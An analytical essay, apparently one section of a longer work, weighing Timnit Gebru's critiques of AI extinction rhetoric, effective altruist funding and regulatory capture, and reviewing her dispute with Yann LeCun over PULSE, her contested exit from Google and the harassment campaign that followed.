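It is also hard to tell whether a company's commercial interests make its warnings about AI more or less credible. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, observe that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products. By that pattern, a company that calls its own product deadly is speaking against its interest, which is a reason to believe it. Gebru answers that in AI, claims of danger serve as advertising. Both effects may be real, so the motive alone is little evidence of whether the warning is true.

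Her argument is weakest when the speaker has no company to promote. At the Truthdig event she said that Bengio, whom she knew, had talked to Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and "all of a sudden" become a "full-blown Doomer". She wondered whether scientists like him want to feel important. That is a guess about his character, and he has published the reasons for his views. She also said that Hinton had called her concerns "minuscule" next to his, which exaggerates what he told CNN. Critics who accuse her of discussing people's motives instead of answering their arguments can fairly cite this event.

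A company's self-interest is a good reason to keep it from writing its own regulations, even if everything it says about extinction is true.

### Following the money

Gebru first made her argument about funding in Wired's *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, published on 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. She wrote that effective altruism was driving AI research and creating "a race to proliferate harmful systems" in the name of safety. She listed billionaires who had paid for it, including Musk, Thiel, Tallinn, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX had just collapsed. Anthropic had raised $704 million, most of it from effective altruist billionaires. An AI safety workshop that advertised FTX's charity as a sponsor offered $100,000 in prizes for the best papers.

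An effective altruist reposted the essay on the movement's forum and proposed a database of such "misinformation", but didn't identify any errors. One commenter opposed the database and dismissed such articles as "bad-faith hit-pieces". Another disputed Gebru's inference that investors' interests had taken over the safety research they funded, and then endorsed the recommendations in her 2021 paper.

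The sums are correct. FTX and its sister company put $500 million into Anthropic, 71% of the $704 million, but this was an investment, not a gift. The essay also moves quickly from speaking at an effective altruist conference, as Thiel and Musk did, to belonging to the movement. Two of its main examples of harm, Meta's Galactica and Stability AI's image generator, came from companies to which it traces no effective altruist money. It connects them only through the race that OpenAI's GPT-3 supposedly started.

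Arguing from association has led to similar errors elsewhere. A chart in Globaia's guide lists $5.16 million from Open Philanthropy, a large effective altruist funder, as money for Musk's company xAI, but the grant went to the Center for AI Safety, whose director advises xAI.

Swoboda and colleagues say there is no evidence that talk of extinction caused the investment boom, since ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. One of them, Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these risks, but that doesn't refute their argument, any more than tracing TESCREAL ideas to Galton refutes those ideas. The better reply is that ChatGPT came from OpenAI, whose founders said they were worried about AGI, and which took a $30 million grant from Open Philanthropy in 2017. Gebru is right on an important point here, since fear of AGI helped fund the company that set off the boom.

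The same test applies to DAIR. The MacArthur Foundation, one of its funders, has no AI product to sell, so it has less reason than an investor to want a particular result. But foundations choose whom to support, and DAIR needs their grants. If "research priorities follow the funding", as Gebru wrote in Wired, that includes research on the conditions of data workers. The funding may help explain why DAIR studies these workers, but it isn't evidence that they were well paid.

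### The pause letter

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reported that the Musk Foundation had given the institute about $4.2 million in 2021, more than any other listed donor. Musk also signed the letter, and Gebru says he announced his own AI company the next day. Globaia's guide puts the gap at three months, but her point about his consistency still holds.

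The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", and on 31 March the paper's four listed authors replied. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes them agreeing with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but saying that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they say that the harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations" and ask regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploited labour.

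The statement objected mostly to the letter's reasons. Two years earlier, "Stochastic Parrots" had asked whether language models could be too big, and a pause would have stopped the biggest ones from growing for six months. The statement also described the institute as a longtermist organisation that hopes for posthumans and space colonies. That is a reason to be wary of the institute's other plans, but it doesn't make the pause a bad idea. Gebru's own proposals at the Truthdig event included making companies disclose their training data and get permission before using people's work. A government could have introduced both requirements during a pause.

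### Regulatory capture

By 2026 Gebru had shifted her main criticism from donors to chief executives. In October she told Democracy Now! that companies lobby for self-regulation to avoid being held "liable through existing laws". The next month she told Duran that their warnings carry a coded message that the machine will bring utopia if "the good guys" control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does.

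She also said that OpenAI and Anthropic had been "amping up this rhetoric" because they wanted defence contracts and were about to sell shares to the public, and that they were now using it as an excuse not to sell. Her explanation fits both selling shares and not selling them, so neither outcome is evidence for it. Anthropic did file to go public on 26 October, as Fortune reported.

Other writers share her worry about capture without making the TESCREAL argument. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to say no regulation is needed, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to supply the solution. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, calls the executives' apocalyptic talk "a misdirection play". He complains that Altman and Amodei speak like passive witnesses to a danger that someone else should prevent.

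Gebru has good evidence that companies prefer to police themselves. She recalls that OpenAI asked the US Congress for regulation, then suggested it might leave the European Union when the EU wrote some. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026) found investors and founders in San Francisco delighted with the White House's hands-off approach.

Her evidence that talk of extinction gets AI companies what they want is weaker. Businesses have always liked light regulation, and Trump didn't need to fear superintelligent AI to offer it. When California's legislature passed a bill on AI catastrophes in 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because he thought it might burden the state's AI companies. If warnings of catastrophe were a tool for capturing regulators, such laws should suit the companies.

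### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Some people do set present harms aside as Gebru describes. When someone asked Tegmark about harms such as biometric surveillance, he replied that once everyone is extinct "all these other issues cease to even matter". It is harder to tell whether such remarks change what other people care about.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, run between February and June 2024. The first included 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the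 New York Times so differences in writing wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each harm was within ten years and how much it would matter.

The frightening headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't lower people's ratings of its capacity to cause immediate harm, which rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment. Participants in every group thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

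One result in the second experiment favored Gebru's argument. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the number of tests, this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051, against 0.05). The third, larger experiment found no such drop. Hoes and Gilardi call the results on impact mixed, which is more cautious than their paper's title.

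This is good evidence that a few alarming stories don't make the public forget about bias or job losses. It can't show what years of such stories do, and it doesn't test Gebru's claim, which is mainly about legislators and funders. A person filling in a survey can give every danger a high score, but a committee has limited time for hearings and a foundation has a limited budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise says that the experiments don't settle questions about agenda-setting, funding and regulatory attention.

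Swoboda and colleagues call the claim that talk of existential risk distracts legislators from present harms "largely unsupported". They point out that President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs, and that Newsom signed laws against deepfakes in the same period as his veto. They concede that the British government's AI Safety Summit concentrated on existential risk, but think that normal for an international meeting. Their evidence shows that attention to present harms didn't collapse, but not how much attention those harms would have received if nobody had been talking about extinction, because ChatGPT made every question about AI more prominent. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* makes a different argument, that the apparent inevitability of AGI gives governments an excuse to do nothing.

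The evidence on funders is just as incomplete. Brennan notes that Open Philanthropy divides its money between helping people alive now and helping people in the future, so effective altruist money doesn't all go to one cause. Gebru and Torres do give an example of lost funding. An executive at Lesan AI, a start-up that translates Ethiopian languages, reported that investors had walked away because they believed OpenAI and Meta had made the company obsolete, although the big models translated those languages badly. The investors' decision rested on an exaggerated idea of what general models could do, not on concern about extinction.

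## Online disputes, the Google exit and harassment

Complaints about Gebru's manner go back at least to June 2020, when she was still at Google and argued on Twitter with Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist and a winner of the 2018 Turing Award. The argument ended with LeCun leaving Twitter. Six months later Gebru lost her job, and strangers attacked her online throughout the following winter.

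### The argument with Yann LeCun

The dispute began with PULSE, a Duke University program that takes a pixelated photo of a face and produces a sharp one that would match the original if shrunk. Many faces could match the same pixelated photo, so the result is a guess. On 20 June a Twitter user gave the program a pixelated photo of Barack Obama, and it produced the face of a white man.

LeCun wrote the next day that "ML [machine learning] systems are biased when data is biased." He explained that the network had learned from mostly white faces, and that the same system trained on data from Senegal would make everyone look African. Andrey Kurenkov, then a doctoral student at Stanford, wrote an account of what followed for The Gradient. Gebru replied that "you can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias" and pointed LeCun to a tutorial she had given on the subject. She asked him to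 listen "for once" to people from marginalised communities, if only because of the worldwide protests that followed George Floyd's death.

LeCun answered on 22 June with 17 tweets. He denied that he had blamed bias on data alone, and listed five causes: the data, the features a system uses, its architecture, its objective and how people deploy it. He ended by asking for a "non-emotional and rational" discussion in which nobody assumed bad intent. Gebru wrote that she had "better things to do than this", and LeCun said he was sad that she wouldn't discuss the substance.

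On 25 June LeCun told Gebru that he admired her work and was sorry "that the way I communicated here became the story". According to Synced's *Yann LeCun Quits Twitter Amid Acrimonious Exchanges on AI Bias*, Gebru compared this to apologies like "I'm sorry that's how it made you feel", and said that his way of communicating had become the story because it was part of "a pattern of marginalization". Earlier that day, VentureBeat reported, he had written a Facebook post endorsing an anonymous Twitter user's view that social justice movements damage people's ability to debate. He left Twitter that Sunday, asking everyone to stop attacking each other, and in particular to stop attacking Gebru.

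### Who was right about PULSE?

LeCun was mostly right about PULSE itself. According to the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *New AI is amazing at depixelating images*, its developers wrote that the bias was "likely inherited from the dataset", though they allowed for other factors. They also cited a study of artificially generated faces in which 72.6% were white and 10.1% Black. *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes* (2021) reported a test of PULSE using an image generator trained on a balanced set of pictures, half of them of cats. PULSE appeared to meet three measures of fairness, except when the input was a single pixel.

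But an algorithm can make a bias in the data worse. Suppose 70 of every 100 faces that fit a blurred photo are white. A program that always picks the most likely kind of face will draw a white one every time, while one that picks at random from the faces that fit will draw a white one about 70% of the time. Several researchers told LeCun that the choice of method matters. One was Goldberg, who agreed with Gebru that data was only part of the problem, though he criticised "Stochastic Parrots" the following year.

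Her objection was also broader than PULSE. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and teacher, wrote *How “Unbiased” AI Can Lead to Biased Outcomes* after colleagues asked him about the exchange. He imagines an AI system that helps payday lenders set interest rates, and whose data and model treat every group fairly. In California, these lenders can charge 459% annual interest on a 14-day loan of $100, or about $17.60. They target people with low incomes, and Black Americans use the loans disproportionately, so even a fair algorithm will hurt Black Americans more than others. Better data can't fix this, because the harm comes from the loan.

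LeCun had listed deployment among the causes of bias, so he and Gebru disagreed less than it seemed. His first tweet didn't say that data was the only cause, although it was easy to read that way. They did differ over responsibility. LeCun thought that engineers who build products need to worry about bias more than researchers do, while Gebru's tutorial told researchers that they couldn't "shy away" from the effects on society. As Gebru would have recommended, the Duke team added to their paper a section on bias and a model card, a kind of documentation she had helped to invent.

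Kurenkov thinks LeCun was defensive and condescending because he lectured an expert on her own subject and then criticised her emotions. That is fair, but Gebru also made the conversation hard to continue. It was reasonable to refer LeCun to her tutorial, which the conference's organisers had called "required viewing for us all", but telling him to "just listen" was not an argument. Her expertise was a good reason to take her seriously, but belonging to a marginalised group doesn't establish why PULSE produced an image of a white man.

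### Two accounts of December 2020

Gebru told Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, about "Stochastic Parrots" while she was drafting it that autumn, and he replied that he would "definitely learn from reading it". On 19 November a vice-president, Megan Kacholia, gave her until the 27th, the day after Thanksgiving, to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names. Simonite (2021) reports in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* that her manager, Samy Bengio, had a document listing the paper's supposed flaws but was allowed only to read it to her. Gebru spent Thanksgiving writing a six-page response. Kacholia replied by asking her to confirm that she had withdrawn the paper or removed the names.

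On 1 December Gebru sent two emails. In the first, she told Kacholia she would take her name off the paper if Google explained who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more open process for future papers. Otherwise, she would leave after she had time to prepare her team.

The second email went to a mailing list for women at Google Brain, the company's main AI laboratory, and their allies. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* published it in full. Gebru told her colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity "because it doesn't make a difference", accused the company of "silencing marginalized voices", and suggested looking for ways to pressure it from outside.

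Kacholia rejected the deal the next day. She wrote that Gebru's employment should end "faster than your email reflects", because parts of the message to the mailing list were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Gebru was on holiday in Texas and first learned of the decision when a member of her team asked whether she had resigned.

| Point in dispute | Gebru | Google |
|---|---|---|
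| Notice of the paper | She told the press and policy staff before writing it and sent it to more than 30 researchers | The authors shared it a day before the deadline, and the company requires two weeks |
| The objections | Nobody would say who had made them or let her discuss them | The paper ignored research on efficiency and on reducing bias |
| How her job ended | Google fired her | Google accepted her resignation |

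The two accounts of the review are partly compatible. Dean wrote in his email to staff that someone approved the paper before the reviewers had replied, so Google had allowed it to be submitted. His objection about energy use had some merit, since Patterson and colleagues later showed that one of the paper's figures was far too high. But authors normally fix a missing citation by adding it, and the conference's reviewers accepted the paper.

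Gebru threatened to resign and told Bloomberg so, according to *Google ethics researcher's departure renews worries the company is silencing whistleblowers* (Kahn, 2020). But she proposed to leave only if Google refused her conditions, and only after a transition. Google instead ended her employment at once and gave her behaviour as a reason, which it would hardly have needed to do if it were only accepting a resignation. "Fired" is therefore the better word for what happened on 2 December, even if she had made her departure likely.

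A petition called the dismissal "unprecedented research censorship". By 15 December more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed it, according to an interview with Gebru in MIT Technology Review, though most of them can't have known what had happened between her and Kacholia. Google fired Mitchell, Gebru's co-lead, in February 2021, saying that she had taken confidential documents. People inside the company told Simonite that Mitchell had been using a script to search her own email for notes on discrimination. Dean later apologized that the company had not handled Gebru's exit "with more sensitivity", but Google still maintained that she had resigned.

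### What her colleagues said

Simonite's article has the most detailed evidence about how Gebru behaved at work. An unnamed Google researcher told him that her behaviour was "very far outside the norm", and described an argument in the summer of 2020 on a mailing list for new AI papers. A man had posted an enthusiastic message about a text generator. Gebru replied with another researcher's warning that such systems could produce racist and sexist language. When others went on discussing the system without mentioning her comment, she accused them of ignoring her, which she called a common and toxic pattern. The unnamed researcher said such incidents made some people avoid her, or avoid technical subjects that might lead to an argument about race and gender. Gebru accepts that the exchange became heated, but says it forced people to pay attention to how Google treated women.

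Other colleagues valued her bluntness. One who had worked with her and Mitchell on product changes said they had learned most from "the most critical voices". In another dispute, Gebru and a colleague warned Dean that a male researcher had previously been accused of sexual harassment. The man's lawyers accused the two women of defamation, and Google's lawyers advised them to hire their own. He left the company after several people there accused him too.

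Some people at Google thought that Gebru had behaved badly for a corporate researcher and that the company had responded clumsily. Everything Simonite reports is consistent with this, but most of his sources are anonymous, and they can't show how common either opinion was.

### Do she and her allies punish disagreement?

Pedro Domingos, an emeritus professor of computer science at the University of Washington, makes this accusation in Quillette's *Beating Back Cancel Culture* (2021). In December 2020 he objected on Twitter to the ethics reviews that NeurIPS, the field's main conference, had introduced for papers. He says a "small mob of social-justice radicals" then called him a racist and a misogynist, and that its leader asked the conference to ban him and published a list of people who had liked or shared his posts. Many of them were junior researchers.

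Domingos doesn't name the leader in his story, but GeekWire identifies his main opponent as Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who also directed research at the chip company Nvidia. She deleted the list and apologised. Domingos mentions Gebru in the essay only for her views on bias. He says several "ringleaders" were professional AI ethicists but doesn't name them.

Domingos's complaint about the list is justified, because junior researchers can become afraid to disagree when a senior one publishes their names for liking a post. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, called ethical review "absolutely essential" but told GeekWire that it was "hard to argue" with what Domingos said about online attacks. Neither the list nor Etzioni's remark shows that Gebru punished anyone.

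Domingos, who didn't work at Google, said on Twitter that Gebru "was creating a toxic environment within Google AI". He later shared screenshots from an anonymous forum for employees as proof of what people inside Google thought of her. His university department objected to his language, particularly the word "deranged", and asked him to make clear that he spoke only for himself.

Domingos's own advice also weakens his complaint. In his Quillette essay, he tells readers never to insult their opponents, but then to "mock them mercilessly" and "goad them into overreaching". He also recommends turning the other side's weapons against them, and he believes that pressure from Anandkumar's employer made her apologise. When Gebru once lost her temper and told him to go fuck himself, he replied by citing this as an example of how an AI ethicist speaks to a colleague.

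### Civility and power

Gebru thinks that demands for civility protect people who have power. She told MIT Technology Review that at Google it felt as if someone were shooting at her and others were trying to stop her "from screaming" instead of stopping the shooter. Her defenders use the term "tone policing" for criticising how someone makes a complaint in order to avoid answering it.

Google's treatment of her is good evidence for this. She asked what was wrong with her paper, and the company ended her employment and complained about her email. Her exchange with LeCun is more mixed evidence. He criticised her tone only at the end of a long thread about the subject they were disputing, but she already knew most of what was in the thread.

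Her argument doesn't justify every harsh reply. It depends on the angry person having less power, and this can change from one conversation to the next. Gebru had less power than Dean in 2020, but a well-known researcher with a large following has more power than a student who liked a tweet the researcher objects to. Someone can also refuse to be polite about a serious wrong and still explain what the other person has misunderstood.

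### The harassment

In March 2021, The Verge's *Timnit Gebru was fired from Google — then the harassers arrived*, by Zoe Schiffer, documented the harassment campaign that followed Gebru's exit in December 2020. Anonymous accounts and emails called her a bitch, told her to "go back to Africa", and said that Google had hired her only because she was Black. Two Twitter accounts criticising her claimed to belong to Google employees, one using a photo of a Black man and the other describing its owner as Latinx. A Google spokesperson confirmed that neither person worked there. Gebru suspected that many such accounts were fakes created to harass her, but The Verge didn't establish who ran them.

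The most persistent attacker who used his real name was Michael Lissack, who had exposed fraud on Wall Street in the 1990s and later pleaded guilty to harassing executives at his former firm. He tweeted about 2,000 times in 17 days, mostly about Gebru's case. He reported Bender to her university for "research misconduct" and told Alex Hanna, a member of Gebru's old team, that she was "next". When a doctoral student quoted Domingos's essay, Lissack posted a statement in which she had discussed her mental illness. He told a woman who was collecting screenshots of his tweets, "You have been warned", and emailed her husband.

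Twitter suspended Lissack on 1 February 2021 and restored his account eight days later. He called the post about the student "an error". He defended the warnings by saying that the woman had organised the campaign to ban him.

Lissack had also written a critique of "Stochastic Parrots", *The Slodderwetenschap (Sloppy Science) of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), which calls the paper's reasoning and use of evidence sloppy science. In an email to Domingos, he complained that the paper was an opinion piece not presented as one, and that it had too little discussion of trade-offs and competing hypotheses. The first complaint has limited force, since the paper plainly reports no new experiments and bases its argument on earlier studies. The complaint about trade-offs is more serious, and Google's reviewers had likewise said that the paper was too bleak. Goldberg had also objected to the paper's politics,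 but without harassing anyone.

Domingos promoted Lissack's critique and welcomed him back after the suspension, but The Verge doesn't report that Domingos sent racist messages or threats. Gebru still holds Domingos and Dean partly responsible, saying that such men "hide behind civility and enable the trolls". Dean said nothing about the campaign for months, although people kept tagging him in posts about it. On 1 March he wrote that he had asked Lissack to stop contacting people who didn't want to hear from him, and that such behaviour had "no place in scientific discourse". Dean could have said so earlier, but his silence doesn't show that he wanted the abuse.

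In response to the claim that she was cancelling people, Gebru told The Verge that she was the one who had lost her job.

### Threats against Torres

Torres, who wrote the TESCREAL paper with Gebru, has received death threats and harassment, and accuses effective altruists of intimidating their critics. Brennan condemns the threats but denies that the movement's ideas cause them. Brennan points out that people online send death threats over films they dislike, and argues that if even one person in ten thousand thinks this is acceptable, every prominent critic will get some threats, but the other 9,999 people aren't to blame. According to Brennan, no notable thinker in effective altruism, transhumanism, rationalism or longtermism supports harassment.

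This is a good answer to the charge that anonymous threats show what a movement believes. By the same reasoning, Gebru isn't responsible for every stranger who insulted LeCun on her behalf. The answer doesn't cover quieter forms of intimidation, such as a funder or senior colleague warning someone not to publish. Showing that this happened would require evidence of what particular people did. The effective altruist who proposed a database of Gebru's "misinformation" is a weak example, because another member of the forum opposed the idea.

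### What conduct can show

A rude person can be right about training data, and Lissack's harassment doesn't make his critique wrong. Conduct matters because it affects whether people can find out who is right. When Masley, a blogger, challenged the water figures in the journalist Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, Hao thanked him for engaging with it. She told him that one figure came from a freedom of information request to a water agency and offered to send him the document, which would let him check the figure without having to trust her.

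An unrefuted claim also deserves more confidence if critics could safely have challenged it. If some of Gebru's colleagues avoided technical subjects because they feared an argument with her, their silence is weak evidence that they agreed. The same applies to Google, which had much more power to silence people. After her exit, the Google researcher Nicholas Carlini complained in an internal email that company lawyers had changed another paper on language models, playing down the problems it reported and removing references to Google's own technology.
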